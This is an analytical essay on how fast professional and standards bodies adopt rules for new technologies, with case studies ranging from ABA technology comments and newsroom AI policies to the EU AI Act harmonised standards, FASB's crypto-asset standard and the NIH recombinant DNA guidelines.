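The opinion numbers give a rough idea of how many are missing. The oldest in the package is number 454 and the newest is 502. If the committee numbers its opinions consecutively, it issued 49 over that period, and the package draws on about one in six. The share that reached the official text must be somewhat higher, because earlier amendments may have taken in others, and some opinions apply a rule so directly that they need no new comment. A proper estimate would follow all 49 from publication and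 treat those still outside the text as censored.

Technology opinions get no obvious priority. The package includes the opinion on online criticism, which waited five years. It leaves out a 2017 opinion on email and other electronic communications, which Ambrogi described as a major ruling, and the ABA's 2024 opinion on generative AI.

ABA advice goes through two delays before it reaches a state's rules. The first is between the ABA's opinion and a model comment, which may never come. The second is between the model comment and the state's adoption of it, with a median of about four years. The two figures cannot simply be added, because they come from different samples and the first has the biases just described, but a decade is a reasonable guess for the whole process, and two or three years would be unusual.

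States can also change their rules without waiting for the ABA. Colorado adopted the technology comment in 2016, then amended it in 2026 because of AI and added a further comment beside it, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*. The state's supreme court made these changes after a public comment period and a hearing, without a new ABA model text to copy. In August 2026, a committee of the New York City Bar Association asked for a national framework on AI in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

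## Why organisations copy one another's rules, and what that implies for speed

Rhode Island's supreme court adopted the ABA's sentence on technology, with one phrase changed, nearly fourteen years after the ABA wrote it. In 1938 the IOC copied the athletics federation's doping rule almost word for word. Sociologists explain such copying with the theory of institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in one field to become alike. The theory explains why rules look the same much better than it explains when they arrive, and a forecaster has to add several assumptions to estimate a lag from it.

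### Three sources of similarity

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out the theory in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which Beckert (2010) describes as one of the most cited articles in sociology. They asked why hospitals, colleges or firms in the same line of work end up so much alike, when most researchers had been asking why organisations differ. They studied the organisational field, meaning the suppliers, customers, regulators and rivals that make up one area of activity.

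In their account, the first organisations to adopt a new practice usually want to perform better. Once enough of them have it, the practice becomes the mark of a proper organisation, and the rest adopt it to be accepted as one, whether or not it helps them. They describe three mechanisms:

- Coercive: an organisation responds to pressure from others on which it depends, or from the expectations of the society around it. A sports federation that refuses the World Anti-Doping Code cannot take part in the Olympics.
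- Mimetic: an organisation that is unsure what to do copies a similar one that seems more successful.
- Normative: people who have had the same professional training, belong to the same associations and move between employers bring the same ideas of good practice with them.

DiMaggio and Powell warn that one case can involve more than one mechanism, and that observers may find them hard to tell apart.

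They derive twelve hypotheses. They expect an organisation to copy apparently successful ones more closely when it doesn't know which methods will achieve its goals, or when the goals themselves are vague. They also expect an organisation to resemble its neighbours more if it hires by academic credentials and if its managers take part in trade and professional associations. Whole fields should grow more alike where the professions are strong, and should do so faster where the technology is uncertain.

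The last of these concerns pace, and so does a hypothesis that fields converge faster when their members can see fewer alternative models. DiMaggio and Powell also mention a tipping point after which adoption speeds up, but acknowledge that this prediction needs refining. They give no starting event, unit of time or numerical estimate. The theory predicts similarity, so it would be equally consistent with a profession whose members all adopted the same rule in one year and one whose members took fifty.

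Beckert notes that later research has concentrated on how institutions become alike and neglected how they diverge. A forecaster who takes cases from this literature therefore risks the same selection bias as one who starts from surviving rules.

### Turning similarity into a lag

To predict timing, a forecaster has to estimate when the pressure begins, how much each adoption raises the chance of the next, how quickly a body can act once it wants to, and whether some bodies will hold out whatever the others do.

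The simplest model gives every body without a rule the same hazard rate in a given year:

h = a + bF

Here F is the share of the field that already has the rule, a is the chance that a body would adopt it in a given year with no example to follow, and b is the strength of imitation. Suppose a is 2 per cent and b is 40 per cent. In the first year 2 per cent of the field adopts the rule. In the second year the hazard is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 2.8 per cent. By the start of the eighth year 37 per cent of the field has the rule and the hazard is 17 per cent. The table compares this case with three others. All four use made-up rates.

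| Chance of acting alone (a) | Imitation (b) | Year in which half the field has the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 35th |
| 2% | 40% | 9th |
| 10% | 0 | 7th |
| 10% | 40% | 4th |

Imitation makes a very large difference in fields where few bodies would act alone, but only a modest one where many would. Even strong imitation has little effect in the early years, because few bodies have rules to copy.

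Each mechanism changes the model differently. Coercion raises *a* for every body at once, on a date that a legislator or funder chooses. The parameter *b* represents copying. If bodies pay more attention to prestigious neighbours, one adoption by a leader can count for as much as twenty by unknown bodies, so adoption can speed up suddenly after a long wait. Shared professional training mostly affects *a*, because people who learned the same things tend to reach the same conclusion at about the same time without watching one another. An association that publishes a template saves other bodies the work of drafting their own.

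In the model, the remaining bodies become increasingly likely to adopt until the last one has adopted, but the American states that had not adopted the technology comment became less likely to do so as the years passed. A slow start followed by a rush also does not prove that bodies copied one another, because bodies that decide alone but first need a year or two of consultation produce the same curve.

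### Civil-service reform in American cities

The classic study of when organisations adopt rules concerns municipal jobs. At the start of the twentieth century, elected politicians in most American cities could give jobs to their supporters and dismiss anyone else, a system known as patronage. A civil-service system replaces patronage with competitive examinations and forbids dismissal for political reasons. Congress introduced such a system for part of the federal government in the Pendleton Act of 1883, and cities adopted their own over the following decades.

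Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker traced the adoption of civil service rules by US cities from 1880 to 1935 in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983). Their sample was 252 cities with more than 30,000 residents, according to Anzia and Trounstine's *Civil Service Adoption in America* (2024). New York and Massachusetts required their cities to adopt civil service rules in the 1880s. Ohio did so for police and fire departments in 1902 and for other departments in 1908. Elsewhere, cities mostly decided for themselves, so Tolbert and Zucker could compare cities under a mandate with cities without one.

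Civil service reform spread rapidly where the state required it and gradually where it did not. Among the cities that were free to choose, the reasons for adopting also seemed to change. Tolbert and Zucker found that at first, larger cities adopted earlier, as did cities with a bigger middle class, measured by smaller shares of manufacturing workers and illiterate residents. In later periods, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early adopters were solving their own problems, while the later ones adopted because civil service had become the accepted way to run a city.

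City characteristics stopped predicting adoption, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect, but this is indirect evidence of copying, since the data don't record any city copying another. The same pattern could arise if the cities most influenced by those characteristics had already acted and the remaining cities were more alike. A cause that nobody measured could also have begun to drive adoption.

One candidate for that cause is pressure from city employees. Anzia and Trounstine argue that these employees wanted civil service because it protected their jobs, and that they got it where they were organised. In 1932 firefighters in Salem, Oregon, scattered leaflets across the city in support of a civil-service ordinance. Of the cities that had civil service by 1940, 51 per cent had a branch of the firefighters' union, compared with 19 per cent of cities without it. After adjusting for population,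 region and other differences, cities with a branch were about 25 percentage points more likely to have civil service. The gap shrank to 14 points when the researchers compared cities within the same state.

They do not call the link causal, because civil service may also have made it easier to organise. Still, their data suggest another explanation for waves of adoption. Firefighters formed many branches just before 1920, few in the early 1920s and many again from the late 1920s, and civil service spread in a similar pattern. When a common cause comes in waves, adoption looks contagious even if no city is copying another.

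Their larger dataset also shows how slow diffusion can be. By 1940, 57 years after the Pendleton Act, 38 per cent of 1,371 cities had civil service. That sample excludes 304 cities that had it in every year on record but whose adoption dates are unknown, and counting them all as adopters by 1940 would raise the share to 49 per cent. Hundreds of cities still had no civil service in 1962. The average adopter in 1940 had about 88,000 residents and the average non-adopter about 21,000, so a study limited to large cities, like Tolbert and Zucker's, would have found a quicker spread. Studies of AI rules at famous organisations have the same limitation.

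Outside pressure helped civil service spread, but only to a limited extent. Congress amended the Social Security Act in 1939 to require merit systems for state and local staff who administered certain federal funds, and many governments probably adopted civil service to comply. But the largest surge of adoptions began around 1935, so the amendment can explain only the end of it. The National Municipal League, a reform group, had recommended civil service in its model programme for cities, but this had less effect, and reformers regularly failed to get civil service enacted. Fifty years after the Pendleton Act, only nine states had civil service for their own employees.

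### How a professional association changes its mind

Researchers in this tradition usually treat professional associations as conservative, because associations train members in existing norms and punish departures from them. Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002), in *Theorizing Change*, argue that associations can also help a profession accept something new. They studied chartered accountants in Alberta, Canada, from 1977 to 1997, using annual reports, committee papers, minutes and 25 interviews. Over those years the accountants' official role widened from audit, tax and insolvency to almost any kind of business advice. Their institutes also endorsed multidisciplinary practices, firms that could in principle include lawyers and consultants.

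The researchers describe change in six stages. A jolt, such as a new technology, unsettles established practice. New players appear or existing ones gain influence. Individual organisations try their own solutions. Then someone "theorises" the change, which means naming a general problem and justifying the new practice as its solution. The practice spreads, and members eventually take it for granted. Some practices fall out of fashion before reaching the final stage.

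Theorising is the stage that matters most for speed. In 1980 the president of the Alberta institute, a partner in one of the largest firms, set up a committee on multidisciplinary practice. It reported in 1981 that the practice was desirable and that the institute should amend its rules of professional conduct to permit it. The council reacted with indifference and referred the report to the national institute. The committee's chairman said it "sank without a trace". Greenwood and colleagues think the report probably failed because it said almost nothing about what was wrong with the existing arrangement. The committee had argued instead that the change was historically inevitable and consistent with the profession's high standards.

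Soon, two Alberta banks failed, public inquiries questioned auditors' work, and the market for accounting services worsened. The institutes returned to the subject in four reports between 1986 and 1996. By 1995, fourteen years after the Alberta committee recommended the change, a national advertising campaign was presenting accountants as business advisers in the broadest sense.

Large firms were already offering a wide range of services to global clients by the mid-1980s without waiting for permission, and the institutes' publications explained and supported what they were doing. One managing partner told the researchers that if the biggest firms took a particular course, the association "has to follow". International firms held roughly two-fifths of the seats on the national institute's board and committees for most of the period.

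This is a single case in which the change eventually won official endorsement, and the researchers' account of the 1981 failure is an interpretation. The report may have failed simply because the council passed it to another body. The accountants' new rules also gave members more freedom, whereas many technology rules restrict members, so influential members may have less reason to press for them. A draft rule can exist for years before anything happens, so the committee's formal recommendation would have been a poor guide to when the profession would act. A better signal for forecasters is agreement that a problem exists, together with influential members who want it solved.

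### Rules on paper

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many policies and procedures because outsiders regard them as signs of good management. Having the policy brings trust and resources even if it does nothing for the work, so a rule can spread without changing much of what people do. The policy may even get in the way, because a general rule seldom fits every case and takes time to follow.

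An organisation in that position could drop the policy and lose standing, or follow it and work less well. Many instead keep the policy on paper, let staff carry on much as before, and avoid inspections that might expose the difference. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. It does not have to be cynical, since managers may assume in good faith that competent professionals are doing the right thing.

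Decoupling, or adopting a rule without enforcing it, should make adoption faster. Members have little reason to fight over such a rule, and the body avoids the expense of detecting violations and holding hearings. This could help explain why the athletics federation passed its doping ban so quickly in 1928. Fast adoption can therefore be a sign of weak commitment.

Some rules go unenforced for reasons other than decoupling. When the IOC banned EPO in 1990, it had no test for the drug, so it could not check athletes for it. The organisers of the Los Angeles Olympics had a usable test for testosterone but were reluctant to run it, which is much closer to what Meyer and Rowan describe. Sometimes people are slow to act, as when universities bought text-matching software and instructors took years to start using it. These cases call for different forecasts. A gap between rule and practice caused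 by missing technology should close when the technology arrives, and one caused by slow learning should narrow gradually. A decoupled rule can stay unenforced indefinitely unless an outsider investigates, as the French police did in 1998.

### Fifty-two newsroom policies

Journalism was the first profession whose AI rules researchers studied in detail using this theory. News organisations had an evident problem, since chatbots make factual errors and readers may mistake generated images for real ones. They also had little idea how the technology would develop, and DiMaggio and Powell expect organisations to copy one another under that kind of uncertainty.

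In *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) sought written AI policies from leading news organisations in twelve countries, contacting 207 organisations and obtaining 52 policies. The peer-reviewed version, *Policies in parallel?* (2025), reports that publishers had already begun to converge on points such as transparency and human supervision of AI-generated content. It attributes this convergence, as the likely explanation, to isomorphism (organisations becoming more alike) in response to the uncertainty after ChatGPT's release. National and organisational differences remained, and commercial publishers often went into more detail than public broadcasters, especially on permitted uses and data protection.

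Of the 207 organisations, 52 had policies that were included in the study, ten had a policy they would not share, seven were still writing one, eleven had none and 127 did not answer. So at least 62, or 30 per cent, had a policy by early September 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release. If all 127 that did not answer also had one, the share would be 91 per cent. The true figure is probably nearer 30 per cent, because many policies were easy to find online and organisations without one had less reason to reply.

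Even 30 per cent in nine months is quick, given that the Society for News Design took sixteen years after Photoshop's release to begin a code of ethics. But this comparison overstates journalism's speed. Becker and colleagues chose countries where they knew of AI guidelines or expected to find them, and within each country they approached the leading organisations. Some policies may also predate ChatGPT, because newsrooms already used other kinds of AI. Most importantly, nearly all the documents came from employers, where an editor can issue a policy without a vote or a consultation. Only a few came from press councils and similar bodies, so the study is much better evidence about companies than about professional bodies.

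de-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds (2024), in *Guiding the Way*, analysed 37 openly available guidelines from 17 countries and also found shared principles, including human oversight, disclosure of automated content and protection of user data. Most of the guidelines came from Europe and North America, and the researchers worry that organisations elsewhere will adopt principles written for richer countries. Because the study started from published guidelines, it cannot show what share of newsrooms had one. Its sample probably overlaps with that of Becker and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence of convergence.

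In the Reuters Institute interview *AI newsroom guidelines look very similar, says a researcher who studied them*, Tomás Dodds, one of the researchers, explained how such documents came about. His team became suspicious because the guidelines were so similar and had appeared so quickly. Interviews then showed that an editor-in-chief or a parent company had written many of them without consulting journalists. Dodds also blames academics, who he says pressed newsrooms to produce guidelines by rushing to write papers and give talks about them. He expects rigid, top-down rules to have little effect, because journalists decide such matters by instinct and by talking to colleagues. Some were already using AI without their editors' supervision.

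Meyer and Rowan would expect decoupling under these conditions, but the interview does not show that it happened. Dodds's view of the rules' effect is a judgement based mostly on research in well-funded Dutch newsrooms. Measuring decoupling would require comparing what each policy requires with what journalists do.

### Similar problems or a shared source

Newsrooms may have similar rules because they copied one another, worked from the same template, or faced the same problem and reached the same sensible answer. Requiring a person to check a chatbot's text before publication is an obvious step for any editor who has seen one make things up, and it follows from duties of accuracy that journalists had long before AI. In photography, editors from 15 countries agreed on what counted as manipulation although few of them had written it down, so news organisations can share a norm without copying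 one another's rules.

Becker and colleagues recount that studies of newsrooms' social media guidelines found "no homogeneity", although the platforms work in much the same way everywhere. This is partial evidence that a common problem is not enough to produce common rules. The contrast with AI guidelines is only suggestive, because the earlier studies were small and mostly covered English-speaking countries. AI may also pose a narrower problem than social media.

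Better evidence would link particular organisations. An earlier study of 21 guidelines, which Becker and colleagues cite, found that two outlets with the same owner tended to have similar policies. Dodds's interviews, in which parent companies wrote the rules, support this finding. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms this is coercion, because a newspaper depends on its owner. Press councils and journalists' associations in Germany, Belgium and Spain had also proposed ground rules that newsrooms could have used as a common source. According to the Reuters Institute interview, guidelines that protect users' privacy were mostly European, which Dodds thinks reflects EU regulation. A difference in content that follows a difference in law is stronger evidence of outside pressure than many policies all mentioning transparency.

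The reason newsrooms adopt similar rules matters to a forecaster because each explanation implies a different speed. If newsrooms respond separately to the same problem, their adoption dates depend on when each one meets it. If they copy a leader, few adopt a rule until the leader does. If owners decide, one ownership group can produce twenty policies in a week, and counting these as twenty independent adoptions makes the evidence look far stronger, and adoption far faster, than they are.

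Wording can help to distinguish the explanations when it includes details the problem does not require. Two bodies could easily each decide to ban stimulants, but the near-identical text of the 1928 and 1938 doping rules is very unlikely to have arisen independently. Shared broad themes are much weaker evidence. Becker and colleagues also machine-translated 31 of the 52 policies, so small similarities in phrasing are hard to trust.

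### Testing the theory on AI rules

The theory, with the added assumptions about timing, implies that a field will adopt AI rules slowly until a prestigious body acts, and then quickly. To test this, a researcher would have to identify the prestigious bodies before looking at the dates, then check whether the hazard rate rises after one of them adopts. It should rise most among the bodies that watch the leader most closely. A rise that starts before the leader acts would suggest a shared cause rather than copying.

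The older record gives this prediction limited support. The Journal of Cell Biology, a respected journal, adopted image screening early, but few others quickly followed. Turnitin had thousands of subscribers while Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Stanford still did not use it. The IOC did follow the athletics federation in banning doping, but only after ten years. When a famous organisation moves first, a forecaster should therefore raise the estimate somewhat, but wait for a second and third adoption before expecting a cascade.

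Coercion should make adoption faster, and the civil-service record supports this claim more firmly than any other in the theory. It can be tested for AI by comparing bodies that must have a rule by a fixed date with similar bodies that need not. Adoptions under a mandate should bunch around the deadline. Mandates can come from funders, insurers or courts as well as from statute. A field can also move quickly without one. British universities had no legal requirement to use text-matching software, but they took it up quickly because a public body gave it to them free.

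If bodies copy one another, their wording should also converge. Later rules should resemble the leading body's text more closely than the earliest rules resembled one another, and early adopters' revisions should move closer to that text. If bodies are responding to a common problem, rules written independently should be similar in substance from the start but share no particular phrases. Copying is easy to identify among American state bars that reuse ABA text, because the link is known in advance.

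If Tolbert and Zucker are right that late adopters act mainly to look legitimate, those bodies should do the least to put their rules into practice. A researcher could test this by comparing how much early and late adopters of the same AI rule do to train members, check work and punish breaches, the same number of years after each adopted it. If the late adopters do just as much, they probably had a practical reason for the rule and took longer to act on it. If they do much less, a forecast of when bodies will adopt a binding rule will be far too early as a forecast of when they will enforce it, because a whole field can copy a rule without anyone setting up a way to detect breaches.

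## How procedure sets the minimum time: standards bodies and code revisions

A body that wants to copy a rule immediately still has to follow its own procedure. Most professional bodies don't strictly fix how long that procedure takes, so it is hard to tell how much of a delay it causes. Standards organisations publish the length of each vote, so we can calculate the minimum time they need to produce a rule and compare it with the time they take.

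### The stages of an ISO standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country. Its committees write the standards, and the countries active in a committee are its participating members. The table follows the six stages in ISO's voting rules. The ballot lengths come mostly from *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Standard Norge, the Norwegian member.

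| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start. A simple majority must approve, and at least five must nominate experts. | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes drafts until it agrees on one. | No fixed ballot |
| Committee draft | Participating members comment on the draft and vote. | 8 to 16 weeks, can be skipped |
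| Public enquiry | All ISO members vote, after inviting comments in their own countries. | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 |
| Final approval | All members vote yes or no on the finished text. | 8 weeks, skipped by default |
| Publication | ISO's secretariat processes and issues the text. | A few weeks |

In both the enquiry and the final vote, ISO requires two-thirds of participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against, so a committee that ignores objections risks losing the ballot. ISO also asks for consensus, meaning that no important group maintains its opposition on a matter of substance, though unanimity is not needed. Committees therefore spend much of their time answering comments.

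ISO tells its committees to allow about 16 weeks to prepare, proofread and publish a text that skips the final vote, and about 20 weeks if there is one. A proposal that needed no drafting and met no objections would take 12 weeks for the first vote, 20 for the enquiry and 16 for publication, or about 48 weeks. ISO starts counting only after members approve the project in the first vote, which leaves about 36 weeks. That is consistent with the nine months that Standard Norge gives as the shortest path. During those months the hazard rate is zero, regardless of demand for the standard.

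### How long standards take in practice

ISO standards published in 2002 had taken 3.6 years on average, according to *TMB Communiqué No. 19*, a 2003 report from the board that oversees ISO's technical work. That is almost five times as long as the shortest path. The true average was probably longer, because ISO had cancelled some overdue projects and let them restart at a later stage, so part of the time they took was not counted. The average also excludes projects that ISO cancelled for good.

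The board wanted to cut the time to three years, so from September 2003 it made committees choose a schedule of 24, 36 or 48 months. The draft for public enquiry is due after 18 months on the 36-month schedule and after six on the 24-month schedule, which omits the committee draft. Both schedules then allow 18 months from the enquiry draft to publication, so all the time saved comes from writing the text faster or starting with an existing text.

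Procedure does not explain most of the 3.6 years. Ernst-Peter Ziethen of the German standards body, who chaired the board's task force on the subject, blamed poor project management and what he called the "waiting for the next meeting" syndrome, in which working groups did nothing between meetings. ISO pressed its committees to fix these problems by cancelling projects after five years instead of seven. Committees can reduce such delays with effort, but they cannot shorten a 12-week ballot.

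### International standards on AI

ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), set up a joint committee on AI in October 2017. The committee published its standard on AI concepts and terminology in 2022 and ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its use or development of AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how the organisation checks that its controls work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets this standard.

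The management standard appeared six years after the committee was founded. It also came thirteen months after ChatGPT's release, but that interval doesn't measure ISO's speed, because the committee had begun the work well before then. The standards that respond to chatbots are a better measure. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards agency, the committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and had 48 in development. Its drafts on the risks of generative AI and on the quality of generated output were still unfinished then, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

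The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that also writes standards, took about as long. It approved a project on ethical concerns in system design in June 2016 and published the result, IEEE 7000, in September 2021. The standard describes how engineers can identify the values of people affected by a system and turn those values into design requirements. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is not binding until a contract or law refers to it.

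### The European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on standards more than most laws do. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must show that it broke the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

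CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations that write these standards, set up a joint AI committee in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The deadline was April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. That allowed 23 months, one month less than ISO's fastest schedule. Legislators were still negotiating the Act at the time and published the final text in July 2024. The committee therefore had nine months to work from the final text, about as long as ISO needs for a standard that requires no drafting.

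The committee missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, according to European Parliament Research, and the committee missed that date too. By August 2026 it had finished one of the standards the Commission had asked for, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard in support of the Act.

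The table lists dates in the standard's development. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European trade union confederation produces to widen participation in the committee's work, reported the start of the project. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the close of the approval vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the last two dates.

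| Step | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 | 0 |
| Committee approves the project | by September 2024 | up to 16 |
| Draft goes out for public enquiry | October 2025 | 29 |
| Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 32 |
| Approval vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 37 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 38 |
| Commission cites it in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | 41 |

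Forty-one months is 3.4 years, slightly less than ISO's average for 2002. Counted from the committee's approval of the project, EN 18286 took a little under two years, which is fast compared with ISO's usual pace. Someone who knew ISO's figures in 2023 but nothing about AI would have expected the Commission's deadline to slip by a year or two. That forecast would have been too optimistic for most of the package, since the other requested standards are still unfinished.

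#### Why the committee fell behind

The European committee could not save much time by copying international standards. The Commission prefers these standards where they fit, but it decided that ISO/IEC 42001 had different aims and definitions from the system the Act requires. The committee also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, because of the particular European context. American state courts, by contrast, could adopt the ABA's sentence on technology as it stood. Even copying takes time under a fixed procedure. When the committee proposed to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, the finished text still went through a 12-week enquiry, from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026.

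The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the subject's complexity, requirements that no existing standard covered, and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations seem plausible given the state of the drafts in late 2025, as described in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). About 200 people from 22 countries had registered for the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen. The risk-management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its text. The Commission had found that the cybersecurity draft would not qualify as a harmonised standard, so the drafters were rewriting all of it.

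#### What urgency changed

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations took in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go through a public enquiry, but if that went well, the final vote could be dropped. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next edition, which it would start work on straight after publication. The organisations were thus willing to drop the step that was easiest to give up, a yes-or-no vote lasting a couple of months, and to put off some of the argument until after publication.

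Legislators made the larger concession by moving the law's deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The preamble cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old date. The Commission had proposed it the previous November, so Parliament and the national governments amended the Act in about eight months. They moved faster than the technical committee they were waiting for, which took a single standard from enquiry to adoption in the same period.

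The risk-management standard is the most important one outstanding, and at the start of December 2026 it had only just finished public comment. The Finnish enquiry ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), and the German one from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 took nearly nine months to go from the close of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk-management standard would gain legal effect between the end of March and early August 2027, depending on which country's closing date is the right starting point. The later date would leave companies four months to apply the standard before the law takes effect. Skipping the final vote would save time, but a second round of objections like the 400 of 2025 could easily use up those four months.

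Pressure for more procedure is also growing. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about its institutions, asked the Commission to make the standards process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She has a good case, because companies will use the standards to show that they obey the law, and the drafts are confidential while the committee works on them. But more openness usually adds some time to the process.

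By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025 over several rounds of comment. Drafting took ten months because the experts had to consult interested parties but did not need to win a ballot among them. The code has a weaker legal effect than a standard would, because a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

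### Codes of ethics that go decades without revision

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, has taken longer each time to replace its code of ethics. Its archive of earlier versions contains guidelines from 1966, a code of professional conduct from 1972 and a code of ethics from 1992, which the current code replaced in 2018. The gaps between versions were 6, 20 and 26 years. The 1992 code was in force while the web, smartphones and social media spread.

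Electrical engineers waited even longer. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers, one of the two societies that merged to form IEEE, adopted a code in 1912 that stayed essentially unchanged until 1950. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* dates the modern code to 1974, two years after more than 80 per cent of voting members agreed to add professional activities to the constitution. In 1978, 66 years after the first code, IEEE set up a committee that could discipline members for breaches.

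The procedure for rewriting a code explains only a small part of these gaps. ACM's last revision, with several drafts open to public comment, took about two of the 26 years, and the rest passed before anyone started. A code of ethics consists of general duties, such as avoiding harm and being honest, which seldom become plainly wrong when technology changes, so revision is rarely urgent. Revising part of a code also means reopening all of it. The World Anti-Doping Agency, by contrast, can add one drug to its list each October without reopening the definition of cheating.

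A long revision cycle can make a body look early as well as late. ACM's 2018 code, which calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems, came out more than four years before ChatGPT, but not because ACM foresaw chatbots. If ACM had revised its code in 2010 instead, the code in force when ChatGPT came out would probably not have mentioned machine learning. For a body with no fixed timetable, it therefore helps to know when it last revised its code and whether a revision is already under way. The three gaps between ACM's four codes are too few to predict when the next is due.

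### Crypto-assets and the wait to begin

Accounting for crypto-assets is one of the slowest recent cases, measured from the technology's invention. Bitcoin began operating in January 2009. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose standards bind listed companies, issued its first standard on such assets on 13 December 2023, almost fifteen years later. The standard became compulsory for financial years starting after 15 December 2024.

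In the meantime, accountants applied the existing rules for intangible assets such as trademarks, and the resulting figures were of little use to investors. A company that held bitcoin had to record a loss whenever the price fell below what it had paid, but could not record a recovery until it sold. If it bought a coin for $30,000 and the price dropped to $20,000 and then rose to $60,000, its accounts still showed $20,000. Under the new standard, companies report the current market value.

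The board spent only 19 of the 179 months between Bitcoin's launch and the standard on making the rule. It put the subject on its agenda in May 2022, published a draft in March 2023, took comments until June and issued the final text in December. Before then it had turned down several requests to take up the subject, most recently in October 2020, largely because few companies held enough crypto-assets for the accounting to matter. That changed when some companies began buying bitcoin as a reserve. The software firm MicroStrategy made its first purchase in August 2020, and Tesla announced one of $1.5 billion in February 2021. Respondents to the board's 2021 consultation pressed it to act. The lag from MicroStrategy's first purchase to the final standard was three years and four months, which is close to the ordinary time for a standard.

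FASB's procedure is simpler than ISO's. Its seven members decide by majority vote after public comment, with no ballot of countries or companies. Nineteen months is therefore a useful estimate of how long a small board takes when it consults the public and treats a narrow question as a priority. The fifteen-year figure, like a lag counted from the first photograph, mostly covers years when the technology hardly affected the profession.

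### Recombinant DNA: rules from a funder

Genetic engineering is the usual example of a field that made rules quickly. In November 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues published experiments in which they joined pieces of DNA from different sources and had bacteria copy the result. Other biologists had already begun to worry that such bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, including any that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance genes.

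The letter was not enforceable, but researchers appear to have complied with it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that a few should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, had appointed an advisory committee in October 1974, which began turning the conclusions into detailed rules the day after the conference. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

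The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA came two years and seven months after the 1973 paper and sixteen months after Asilomar. The sixteen months is not much less than the 19 months FASB took on its crypto rule or the two years EN 18286 took. Detailed technical rules seem to need more than a year even when their writers are willing, expert and few. The process started unusually soon. The request to pause some experiments came eight months after the paper, while Bitcoin's accounting problem waited thirteen years to reach FASB's agenda. Most scientists also observed provisional limits while the guidelines were being drafted.

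NIH's power as a funder was one of several reasons it could issue its guidelines on recombinant DNA research quickly. It could make compliance a condition of its grants, so the guidelines took effect on the decision of its director, Donald Fredrickson. The committee argued over several drafts, and Fredrickson heard critics at a public meeting in February 1976, but no one could block him by vote. He issued the guidelines before NIH had published the assessment of their environmental impact. A slower agency might have waited for that assessment.

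The size of the field also mattered. In 1974 only a modest number of laboratories could do these experiments, and the people running them mostly knew one another, so a letter in a journal could reach nearly all of them. That is harder in a profession with hundreds of thousands of members, each of whom can use a chatbot for free.

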